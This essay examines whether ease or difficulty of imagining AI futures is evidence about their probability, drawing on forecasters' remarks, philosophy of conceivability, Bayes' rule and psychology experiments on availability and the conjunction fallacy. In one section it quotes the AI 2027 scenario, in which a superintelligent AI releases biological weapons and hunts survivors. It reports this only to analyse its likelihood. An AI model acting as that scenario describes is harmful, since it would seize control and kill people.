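# How much weight arguments from imaginability deserve in forecasting AI capabilities

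## What an argument from imaginability is

An argument from imaginability infers how likely something is from how easily people can picture it, or from their inability to picture it. People argue this way about elections and wars, and they often do so about what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, because nobody has yet built the systems in dispute and earlier technologies offer only partial parallels. Forecasters can also use measured trends, surveys of researchers and the record of past predictions. But imagining a scene is easier and quicker than consulting that evidence, and people who manage to imagine one, or try and fail, tend to feel that this settles at least part of the question.

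### Three forms

The simplest argument from imaginability is "I can picture it, so it is likely." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the German newspaper *Die Welt* in late 2025 that he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very distant future" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). Taken literally, this describes what Altman can imagine, which hardly anyone is in a position to dispute. Readers will take it for a forecast, although it gives no probability and no date. Altman did make a forecast in the same interview, when he said he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without models that do things humans cannot. One could bet against that forecast, but it is hard to see how a bet on the first remark would be settled.

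The negative form of the argument is "I cannot picture it, so it will not happen." The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi gives a careful version in a video clip from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026), by a colleague of hers at the institute, transcribes the clip and argues against it. Hattiangadi argues that predictions of AI smarter than people by 2030 depend on recursive self-improvement, the idea that machines will soon build machines smarter than themselves. But she says nobody can specify exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to do this, since anyone who could would already have built one. She concludes that the prospect is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern. Hattiangadi is asking for exact instructions, which is more demanding than asking for a picture,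 but she still draws a conclusion about the future from a gap in present understanding.

Häggström replies that the argument proves too much, because it would rule out every technology that does not yet exist, since nobody can state exactly how to build one. The same reasoning would have supported the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 called the hope of power from atoms "moonshine", one day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This reply shows that Hattiangadi's argument is no reason to ignore the matter altogether. It does not settle the harder question of whether a failed search for a method should lower the probability somewhat.

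Another argument from imaginability is "You doubt it only because you lack imagination." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote a mild version in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, excerpted in Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025). Amodei thinks most people "are underestimating just how radical the upside of AI could be", but adds that they underestimate the risks too, and telling people that they underestimate something falls short of accusing them of a defect. A forum exchange in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* comes closer to an accusation. One side suggests that people could probably understand a superintelligent machine's inventions, such as an anti-ageing cure, if someone taught them. The other side answers that this holds only for inventions "of a type we can imagine", and that supposing the machine's inventions will be of that type assumes the conclusion. The answer comes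 with some evidence, namely that people cannot understand certain chess endgames. But it also shifts the dispute from the machine to the doubter, because any invention the doubter can describe is therefore imaginable and cannot count against the claim.

### Possible, probable, and when

All three forms conflate questions that need separate answers: whether something can happen, how likely it is, and when it would happen.

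The best-known AI scenario of recent years is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one ending, a superintelligent system releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker (2026) quotes this vivid passage at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. At most, the passage establishes that someone can tell such a story without obvious contradiction, which leaves open how likely it is. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's coauthors, has separately put the probability that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. That figure covers every route to extinction, including this one.

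The killing in the quoted passage comes in mid-2030, so the year in the scenario's title must belong to an earlier stage of the story. Pinker makes a doomsday forecast sound absurd by remarking that 2027 is about six weeks off. AI 2027 describes 2027 as its forecasters' "modal" year at publication, meaning the single most likely one, and puts their medians somewhat later. A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 12 percent to 2029, 10 percent to 2030, and the remainder to later years or to never. The modal year is 2027, even though this forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that the event won't happen that year, and the median is 2030.

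Disagreements about AI are often about speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into claims that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that such systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Williams points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Someone can accept the direction and reject the speed, which is roughly the position of *Second Thoughts*, a blog whose author has a reputation as an AI sceptic. Its post *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* calls predictions of massive change in the next few years unrealistic, then argues that the long-term effect could be very large. That author and an enthusiast would both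 say they can imagine a transformed world, so asking them that would not reveal their disagreement about speed.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and forecasters describe it by its speed. Proponents of the fastest version called it "foom". In the typical scenario that *Foom & Doom 1* describes, a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, with very little computing power. A *plateau* is a lasting slowdown or halt in the growth of AI capabilities. For plateaus too, whether one will happen is a separate question from when. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, grants that progress will level off eventually, but denies that anyone has a compelling argument that it will do so at a particular point, such as just short of human ability. A plateau is, if anything, easier to picture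 than a takeoff, because one need only imagine next year's models resembling this year's.

Philosophers dispute even the modest step from "I can picture it" to "it is possible". Stephen Yablo (1993) took conceiving of something as fallible evidence that it is possible. David Chalmers (2002) defended a tighter connection, but only for an idealised kind of conceiving that would survive any amount of further reflection. Peter van Inwagen (1998) doubted that imagination tells us much about possibilities remote from everyday life. His example was transparent iron. To judge whether it is possible, we would have to picture an arrangement of iron atoms that lets light through, which is much harder than picturing a see-through lump that people call iron. Similarly, a film can show a computer curing ageing in an afternoon without showing anything about how a computer might do it. These philosophers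 also mean possibility in the widest sense, whether things could have been so in any world at all. A forecaster needs to know whether something is possible in this world, with its physics and its supply of chips, which is much harder to establish by imagining it.

### "Easy to imagine"

The economist Robin Hanson put the matter as a question in *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, a short post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The occasion was a complaint by the writer Will Wilkinson about the columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat had found it easy to imagine middle-class anxiety defining American domestic politics for twenty years, and easy to imagine a Democratic majority that profited from it. The phrase, Wilkinson answered, "has all the virtues of theft over honest toil". It is also easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the Great War and that Wilkinson is writing in German, in a pith helmet. Why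 not imagine American politics turning on the coming "robot gap"? (He meant the robot gap as a joke. A reader in 2026 may find it less funny than he intended, which is a small warning against treating silliness as evidence either.)

Wilkinson's Kaiser example shows that some things are easy to imagine and false, which nobody had denied. Hanson asked whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine, and examples of this kind cannot answer that. His question is about *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster says "30 percent" on a hundred occasions, the event happens on about thirty of them. To answer Hanson, one would collect scenarios that people found easy to imagine and compare the probabilities they gave with how often the events happened. If the events happened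 less often than predicted, ease of imagining had inflated the estimates, and if they happened more often, people had given too little weight to what they could easily imagine.

The post itself does not answer the question. In the comments, one reader thought that others were throwing the heuristic on "the trash heap too soon". This reader argued that picturing an idea in its surroundings reveals problems and opportunities that are not obvious on the surface, but added two cautions. Arguing from an inability to imagine something is arguing from a failed search, and is subject to the same conditions. Arguing from ease of imagining inherits the biases of whatever feeds the imagination. If a scene comes easily because television drama or news has shown something like it, we should be no more confident in the scene than we are that the source is unbiased. The reader wrote, "Usually this is a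 fatal limitation."

Another commenter set up an online forum for new ideas and, after about two months, counted only four or five of their own that were really new. One person's count is weak evidence, but if new ideas come this slowly to someone looking for them, then most of what comes easily to mind must have come from somewhere else, and its source matters.

### Imagination that keeps to the facts

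The philosopher Amy Kind holds that we can trust what we imagine when we constrain it to fit the world as we know it. The stock example is moving a couch through a doorway. If the imagined couch has the right dimensions, turns and tilts as a real couch does, and fits through the imagined doorway, then the real couch will fit through the real one. *Body Schema* (Fogel 2025), a thesis on Kind's theory, separates the two requirements. Under the *reality constraint*, the imagined situation must match the actual one, apart from whatever change the imaginer is supposing. Under the *change constraint*, the consequences must follow as they really would.

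Fogel illustrates the second constraint with a student who writes about 1,000 words in three hours a day and imagines writing 5,000 in four hours with a better laptop. The student has the starting point right, and the laptop may well help, but these changes are not an adequate cause for a fivefold increase. An AI scenario can fail in the same way if it describes today's models, chips and companies accurately but then lets a modest improvement have an enormous effect. Cautious forecasters can break the constraint in the opposite way, by seeing a current model make a mistake and imagining its successors making the same mistake ten years later, as if nothing that happened in those years would have any effect.

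Philosophers disagree about how far this sort of imagining can be trusted beyond furniture. *The Productive Anarchy of Scientific Imagination* (Stuart 2020) reports Timothy Williamson's view that imagination can be reliable for tasks other than those it evolved to serve, because it uses something like the rules of deductive logic, which preserve truth whatever the subject. Stuart replies that success in judging whether one can jump a stream does not carry over to harder matters without a further argument. For AI, Stuart's doubt seems weightier than Williamson's optimism. Logic preserves truth only when the premises are true, and the parties dispute the premises of a takeoff story, such as how much faster research goes once machines do it. People have also had a lifetime of correction when judging streams and doorways, but no practice with takeoffs.

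Stuart objects more radically that no set of constraints could fully explain how imagination helps us learn. Albert Einstein imagined travelling alongside a beam of light and asked what the beam would look like. No human could make the trip or see a light wave that way, yet the exercise helped to inspire special relativity. If Einstein had imagined only what was accurate, he would have lost that inspiration. The example is a good one, but it concerns where ideas come from. The picture gave Einstein something to work out and test, without showing how probable relativity was. A forecaster can therefore use unconstrained imagination to find possibilities and still require constraints before letting an imagined scenario raise an estimate.

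Fogel also sets out a dilemma due to Arnon Levy and Ori Kinberg. If imaginers apply the constraints explicitly, as rules, then they are doing ordinary hypothetical reasoning, and imagination adds nothing of its own. If they apply them implicitly, nobody has explained how the constraints operate. Fogel answers that the body's own sense of movement supplies the constraints when we imagine jumping or reaching. That may be right, but it doesn't help us imagine what happens in AI laboratories. Forecasters can accept the explicit side of the dilemma, however, because other people can check a forecast whose assumptions are written down, and it hardly matters to them whether the reasoning counts as imagination.

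Stuart (2019), in *Towards a dual process epistemology of imagination*, distinguishes unconscious, effortless imagining from conscious, controlled, effortful imagining. Checking a scenario against known facts at every step mostly takes the effortful kind. So when someone says a future was easy to imagine, the ease may be a sign that they have not yet checked it this way.

### Weighing a picture

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much a picture should count. The starting point is ideally a *base rate*: how often events of a given kind have happened. Choosing the kind takes judgment. Someone who files a claim about AI under "the next model is better than the last" will start high, and someone who files the same claim under "one invention takes over a third of the economy's tasks within a few years" will start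 low. Either way, the forecaster converts the starting probability into odds (10 percent is odds of 1 to 9) and multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that people vividly imagined the event in advance:

likelihood ratio = P(vividly imagined beforehand | it happens) / P(vividly imagined beforehand | it does not)

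The vertical bar means "given that". As an invented example, suppose people vividly imagined beforehand 90 percent of the developments that later happened and 60 percent of those that did not. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. A forecast of 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 1.5 raises them to 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 candidate developments, 100 happen and 900 do not. People imagined 90 of the 100 and 540 of the 900, so 90 of the 630 imagined developments happen, or one in seven.

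In this example, the fact that people had imagined 90 percent of what happened makes a difference of only four percentage points, because they had also imagined most of what never happened. Taken alone, the 90 percent would have sounded like strong evidence.

The same invented figures also give the chance that a development people failed to imagine will happen. People failed to imagine 10 of the 100 developments that happened and 360 of the 900 that did not, so the chance is 10 in 370, or under 3 percent. The strength of this argument for doubt depends heavily on the assumption that people foresee nearly everything that happens. If they had instead imagined only 30 percent of what happened and 20 percent of what did not, the ratio would still be 1.5, and vividly imagining a development would still raise its chance from 10 percent to 14. But an unimagined development would now have a chance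 of 70 in 790, or about 9 percent, which is barely below the original 10 percent. How much a failure to imagine should count therefore depends on how good people are at imagining what does happen, which has to be learned from the record.

Any such calculation can count the same evidence twice. If a forecaster pictures a capable AI programmer because of measured trends, and the starting probability already rests on those trends, then the picture adds no new evidence and the forecaster should leave the probability unchanged.

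There is some reason to expect a ratio above 1. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman hold that more frequent things generally come to mind more easily, although other factors also affect how easily they do. For AI, those other factors have a considerable effect. Storytellers choose futures for their drama, and a false future can be as dramatic as a true one. The editor's introduction to Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his remark that it is easy to stage a catastrophe in "the probability-free zone of our imaginations", and lists Frankenstein, the murderous computer HAL, the Y2K bug and a world engulfed by nanotechnological grey goo.

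Hopeful futures are also easy to imagine. AI's leaders have published so many that Axios put together a guide to them. One leader promises that "the discovery of all of physics" will eventually be commonplace, and Amodei's essay alone is 14,700 words long. People who want investment or regulation have reason to make their futures vivid, whether or not those futures will happen.

All this raises the bottom of the fraction. If novelists, film studios, founders and campaigners together make 85 percent of false futures vivid, against 90 percent of true ones, the ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.06, and a 10 percent forecast rises only to 10.5 percent. At a ratio of 1, vividness is not evidence either way, and the forecast stays at 10 percent. Only a ratio below 1 would justify treating a machine uprising as less likely because it has been in so many films, and that would require evidence that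 storytellers make a larger share of false futures vivid than of true ones. A list of famous fears that came to nothing is not enough to show this, because it leaves out the fears that came true.

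## How picturing an event changes its judged probability

In the likelihood-ratio calculation, a mental picture is evidence that a forecaster weighs deliberately, but often picturing the event has already changed the forecaster's estimate. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that imagining an event tends to make people judge it more probable, even when an experimenter chose the event and people learned nothing new by imagining it. The experiments concern elections, illnesses, criminal trials and people's own lives, so applying their results to forecasts about AI is an inference.

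### Answering an easier question

There is no straightforward way to work out how likely a particular couple is to divorce, because the couple has no record of past divorces to count. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people answer such questions with the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely an event is by how easily relevant things come to mind. People may recall similar couples who divorced, or imagine a story that ends in divorce, and if they can do this easily, they judge divorce likely.

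People can sense how hard something would be to recall or invent without finishing the attempt. Tversky and Kahneman gave 42 people seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from nine letters in two minutes. Across 16 problems, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the number of words people produced.

So people are good at judging how easily examples come to mind, but they go wrong when they infer frequency from that ease. In another of the experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. It is easier to search memory for words that start with K than for words with K in third place, such as "ask".

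Some events seem so unusual that people have nothing relevant to recall. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) gave the example of American armed intervention to secure the oilfields of Saudi Arabia within a decade. They suggested that people run a mental model forward and use how easily it reaches the event to judge how readily the real world would produce it. They called this the *simulation heuristic* and compared it to Monte Carlo methods, in which a computer runs a model many times with random variations and counts the outcomes. The comparison overstates what people do, since they manage a few runs at most and judge by a feeling of ease instead of a count.

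People also favour some changes over others when they imagine an event turning out differently. Kahneman and Tversky had students read about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car at a junction, and complete the sentence "If only...". When the story had Jones taking an unusual route home, 33 students undid the accident by changing the route. When he took his usual route but left work early, only 8 changed the route. No student in either group wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner. People preferred changes that restored something normal, which Kahneman and Tversky called "downhill" changes, to changes that introduced something odd.

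From this they drew two hypotheses about forecasting, though they admitted that research was lacking. The first was that people will overestimate the probability of outcomes that come from dramatic turning points and underestimate the probability of those that come from slow, incremental change. People forecasting AI would then give too much weight to a sudden laboratory discovery and too little to a system that gets slightly better every few months until it can do the job. The second was that people will overestimate the probability of an event with one plausible story behind it and underestimate that of an event that could come about in many ways, each unlikely. A sceptic who examines the proposed routes to some capability one at a time, and finds each far-fetched, may make this second mistake by never adding up their probabilities.

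### Imagining on request

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining alone changes a forecast. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Having some students also explain the outcome they had imagined made no difference, which suggests that imagining the outcome mattered more than any reasons they found for it.

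Carroll's second experiment had a more mixed result. Carroll asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match. But they did not predict a better season record, even though teams earn these invitations with good records. Imagining an outcome may affect predictions of a single event more than predictions of a win-loss record, but one null result cannot establish that.

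The students might also have taken the request as a hint about what the experimenter expected. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) offer some evidence against this. They asked homeowners to imagine watching and enjoying cable television, and these homeowners were later more likely to subscribe when they had the chance. People seldom buy a subscription just to please an experimenter. But imagining cable may have made it more attractive to the homeowners without making them think they were more likely to subscribe.

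In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, republished 2012), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested how difficulty in imagining an event affects its judged probability. They told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, and others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with students who had only read about the illness, those who imagined having the easy symptoms thought themselves more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought themselves less likely to.

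This experiment is the closest match to the argument "I cannot picture it, so it will not happen". The illness was hard to picture only because of how its symptoms were described. Few people know what an inflamed liver feels like, but that has no bearing on how fast an illness spreads. Some AI capabilities may be hard to picture for an equally irrelevant reason. For example, a machine doing original research might look like text appearing in a window.

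### Imagining the same thing again

People who work on AI or worry about it picture the same futures repeatedly. Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied this kind of repetition in *Get Real*. Thirty Boston students each listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random. For each of 90 combinations, the students had 12.5 seconds to imagine a positive, negative or neutral encounter involving that person, place and object within the next five years. The next day they imagined half the events once and the other half four times, and rated them on five-point scales.

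| Average rating (1 to 5) | Positive events | Negative events | Neutral events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, imagined once that day | 2.47 | 2.27 | 2.66 |
| Plausibility, imagined four times | 2.81 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ease, imagined once that day | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Ease, imagined four times | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.77 |

Repeated imagining made emotional events seem more plausible, but the rise for neutral events was too small to distinguish from chance. After a single imagining, students had judged negative events the least plausible kind. This fits what half the students said when asked about their futures in general. They expected about 18 percent of their experiences to be negative and 44 percent to be neutral. After four rounds of imagining, the difference in plausibility had disappeared, though the students had learned nothing new about their futures.

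The figures for ease fit poorly with a simple version of the theory, because neutral events also became much easier to imagine, by about 0.7 of a point, yet hardly more plausible. Across students, the rise in plausibility for emotional events correlated at 0.42 with the rise in ease, but at 0.59 with the rise in arousal, meaning how stirring the imagined event was. With 30 students, the gap between those correlations is weak evidence, and neither correlation shows what caused what. A later brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, again found that repeatedly imagined events seemed more plausible, at 2.93 against 2.60.

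Repetition can also have the opposite effect. De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, had people repeatedly imagine how events in their own past might have gone differently. With repetition, people found the alternatives easier to imagine and more detailed, but less plausible. This is presumably because they know how the past turned out, and each return to the alternative reminds them of it. Someone who repeatedly imagines the world of 2040 has no known outcome to be reminded of, and so lacks this check on how plausible the scenario seems.

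The result most relevant to AI is the difference between emotional and neutral events. If the pattern carries over, years of thinking about emotional outcomes, such as a machine that cures cancer or kills everyone, will raise people's confidence in them more than years of thinking about neutral ones, such as a machine that slightly improves insurance processing. This would apply to hopes as much as to fears.

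### Imagining a coincidence

In criminal trials, imagining an unlikely possibility can make people take it more seriously. When a defendant's DNA matches blood from a crime scene, jurors must decide how much weight to give the possibility that the match is a coincidence. Jonathan Koehler, who studies legal decision-making, gave two groups of mock jurors the same DNA evidence, Times Higher Education reported. One group read percentages for the defendant's chance of matching by coincidence. The other read frequencies, such as one in 1,000, worded to draw attention to the chance that other people would match. In the first group, 56 percent thought it 99 percent likely that the DNA was the defendant's, compared with 10 percent in the second.

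That is a very large effect, but the groups differed both in the format of the number and in whom it described. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (Koehler and Macchi, 2004) varied these two factors separately. Mock jurors read about a murder case in which the chance of a coincidental match was always 1 in 100,000. Some read about the chance that "the suspect" would match if he were not the source, and others about the share of "people in the city" who would match. The population was either 500 or 5 million, and the number appeared as either a frequency or a percentage.

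In a city of 5 million, about 50 other people would match, and in a town of 500 probably nobody would. Koehler and Macchi predicted that jurors would doubt the match only when the wording drew attention to other people and the place was also large enough to contain some who matched, and their results fit the prediction. Jurors who read about "the suspect" in the large city could have worked out that about 50 others would match, but the wording gave them no reason to think of those people. In a further comparison, jurors found the evidence more impressive when the researchers used a fraction of a person, which nobody can picture, as in "0.1 out of 100" instead of the equivalent "1 out of 1,000".

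Newell, Mitchell and Hayes, in *Getting scarred and winning lotteries*, disputed the explanation. In three experiments with rare events, such as winning a lottery or being scarred by laser surgery, they found strong effects of giving the chance as a frequency, but little sign that it mattered whether the numbers implied at least one actual case. Koehler and Macchi (2009), in *Comments on "Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries"*, replied that the critics had tested a different theory. They argued, for example, that the lottery question concerned "your" chance of buying a winning ticket, which directs attention to one ticket and not to other winners, and that a 1 percent chance is not rare enough to be hard to imagine. The reply seems right about the lottery question, but it leaves the theory applying to a narrow set of cases, and Koehler and Macchi themselves had seen a weak effect of frequencies.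 Both sides accept that easily imagined examples give a rare event more weight, but they disagree about which wordings make examples easy to imagine.

The jurors who imagined other matches were right to consider them, since fifty other people in the city really would match. But jurors can also give these people too much weight. Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, showed a 70-minute filmed robbery trial to 480 people who had answered a summons for jury duty, and had them deliberate in groups of eight. This was much more realistic than the usual study, in which students read a short summary. A defence expert testified that 10 in every 5,072 white men, or about 57 men in the area, could not be excluded as the source of two hairs. Many jurors were inclined to agree with the defence that this made the match worthless.

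The match was useful evidence. If the true source is certain to match and anyone else has a 10 in 5,072 chance of matching, a match multiplies the odds that the defendant is the source by about 500. But people could easily imagine the 57 men and not the tens of thousands whom the test had excluded. Someone arguing about AI can make the same mistake by listing a few vivid exceptions to a trend and treating the trend as refuted.

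### Is it the ease or the examples?

All these findings allow two explanations. People may be responding to how easily something came to mind, or to what came to mind, since they also think of more examples when examples come easily. Schwarz and colleagues (1991) separated the two by asking people to write down either 6 or 12 examples of times they had been assertive, and then to rate how assertive they were. The people who wrote 12 had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves less assertive. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding 12 examples as a sign that they were not very assertive.

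*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 263 studies of this kind. It found a medium-sized effect on average, but also signs that journals had favoured positive results. Correcting for this could reduce the estimate by up to a third. In the studies closest to the original design, the feeling of ease accounted for between a third and a half of the effect. One suggested explanation for the rest is that people who have to produce many examples also think of more counterexamples. The feeling of ease therefore does influence judgments, but less than textbook accounts of the 1991 experiment suggest.

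The judged probability also depends on who does the imagining. Wänke, Bohner and Jurkowitsch (1997) describe an experiment in which some people generated arguments and others only read them. More arguments persuaded the readers more, the reverse of the effect on those who generated them, because the readers had not struggled to think of any. If the same holds for AI, asking a sceptic to name a dozen ways a machine could acquire some ability may leave the sceptic more sceptical, while providing a finished list of a dozen ways may have the opposite effect, even though neither changes the actual probability.

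Imagining an event may also influence expectations in ways that involve neither ease nor examples. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) found in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* that people with many depressive symptoms felt more in control of their goals after vividly imagining events, even events unrelated to those goals. This can't have happened because the goals themselves had become easier to picture.

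### Where ease is a good guide

In everyday life, people are often right to judge how common an event is by how easily they can imagine it, because they see common events repeatedly and repetition strengthens memory. Someone who finds a late train easier to imagine than a derailed one is drawing on years of experience with trains.

Ease of recall becomes an unreliable clue to frequency when something else makes examples memorable. Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names, in which 19 belonged to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous. AI's triumphs and blunders are both famous, while the many tasks it does adequately get little attention. Whether a forecaster more easily remembers the triumphs or the blunders probably depends on what that forecaster reads.

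An unprecedented technology presents a further difficulty, because people have no instances of it to remember. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by Robert Kates, which found that people who managed land on flood plains treated the worst flood of recent experience as roughly the worst possible and had difficulty imagining a larger one. This error favours cautious forecasts of new technology, as does another that Tversky and Kahneman observed. They gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. A second group, who saw the same numbers in ascending order, gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. People had apparently worked out the first few steps and guessed the rest from those, which badly underestimates anything that compounds. Someone who judges AI by the last few steps of its progress may also underestimate it, if that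 progress compounds.

*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that people who have time to consider only a few possibilities make better choices if they deliberately imagine extreme outcomes, good and bad, more often than those outcomes occur. This is a good reason to consider an AI disaster when deciding what precautions to take, but it doesn't show that one is probable. People who choose which possibilities to consider by their importance have to correct for that choice before estimating how often they happen.

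Measured frequencies can correct probabilities judged from imagination. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports that, during the Covid pandemic, people perceived the risk of infection more accurately after imagining its consequences and seeing real figures for the risk. Health authorities have such figures for a pandemic in progress, but nobody has them for how often human-level AI transforms an economy.

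### Imagining the opposite

If picturing an outcome raises its judged probability, the obvious remedy is to picture the opposite too. Doing so takes deliberate effort. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that once people have a compelling scenario, they find it harder to generate others, especially ones that end differently.

The classic test is *Considering the opposite* (1984), by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. People with firm views on capital punishment usually judge a study more favourably when its results support them. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way had it produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more than the first. Evidently people who try to be fair believe they already are, and need a more specific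 instruction.

Cowley (2017), in *'The Innocent v The Fickle Few'*, found that mock jurors returned fewer guilty verdicts when the judge directed them to consider all possible explanations of the evidence. This shows that the instruction changed verdicts, but not that it made them more accurate. In Cowley's other experiment, with 16 people in each group, a subtler prompt had little effect by itself. Cowley added the word "nonetheless" to the DNA evidence to bring other suspects to mind, but 69 percent of those who read it chose "guilty", compared with 63 percent of those who did not.

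The remedy can also backfire, for the reason that Schwarz's experiment on assertiveness suggests. In *When debiasing backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as having been predictable all along. When they asked people to list ten ways the event could have turned out differently, the bias grew, because the difficulty of finding so many made the actual outcome seem inevitable. A forecaster who tries this remedy should therefore look for two or three good alternatives and not treat the difficulty of finding a tenth as evidence.

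Another problem with AI forecasting is that opposite outcomes are not equally easy to imagine. A forecaster who pictures a sudden takeoff and then a plateau will find the plateau easier to picture, and may overcorrect. The instruction that Lord and his colleagues used avoids this problem because it applies to evidence rather than imagined outcomes. Someone who takes a jump in a model's test scores as a sign of takeoff can ask whether a year without improvement would have counted equally against takeoff. A sceptic who dismisses the jump can ask whether they would also have dismissed a flat year.

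## How detail affects a scenario's credibility and its probability

People who imagine an AI future usually add details such as a year, a company, or a reason governments fail to react. These details make the scenario easier to follow and believe, but each one is another thing that has to come true. The experiments on imagining an election or an illness had no correct answer to compare people's estimates with, but estimates for detailed scenarios can be checked against the rule that adding a detail to a scenario cannot raise its probability.

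### The conjunction rule

The *conjunction rule* is that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which a laboratory automates its research and then cures a disease is also a future in which it automates its research. The exact relation is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and since P(B | A) is at most 1, multiplying by it can never raise the result. This holds whether or not A causes B.

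Hardly anyone disputes that A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. But Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people regularly break this rule when B improves the story. In their best-known problem, people read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". When the problem described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

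To test whether people took "probable" to mean something like "fitting", Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet that did not mention probability. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and students would win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. Of those playing for real money, 65 percent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green added at the front, so it can never win when the shorter one loses, but its larger share of green makes it look more like the die. When another group saw the arguments for both sequences written out, 76 percent picked the correct argument, so people can apply the rule but often fail to notice that it applies.

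### The invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman also put forecasting questions to 245 students and to 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some estimated the probability of an outcome in 1983, and others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
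|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that suits estimates ranging from under one in 10,000 to one in two. The professionals judged the diplomatic break more than three times as likely when it came with an invasion, although a break for any reason must be at least as likely as one that follows an invasion.

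Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Likewise, people who read a published AI scenario see the detailed version and seldom estimate the probability of the outcome alone. By the rule, the two averages cannot both be right, but the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. Reading about the invasion may have reminded one group of a route to a break that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14 percent was too low.

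Some details add more credibility than others. In another problem, two groups ranked possible police conclusions about a secretive importer, Mr P. One group's list included "killed one of his employees", and the other's included "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". The second group ranked the version with the motive higher than the first group ranked the version without it. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive or cause has this effect when it explains the event, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind anyway. They suspected that the oil effect was small because anyone who pictures a large fall in consumption already thinks of high prices. The details that add the most credibility to an AI scenario are therefore probably the clever ones, such as an unexpected reason why a company would release a model it distrusts.

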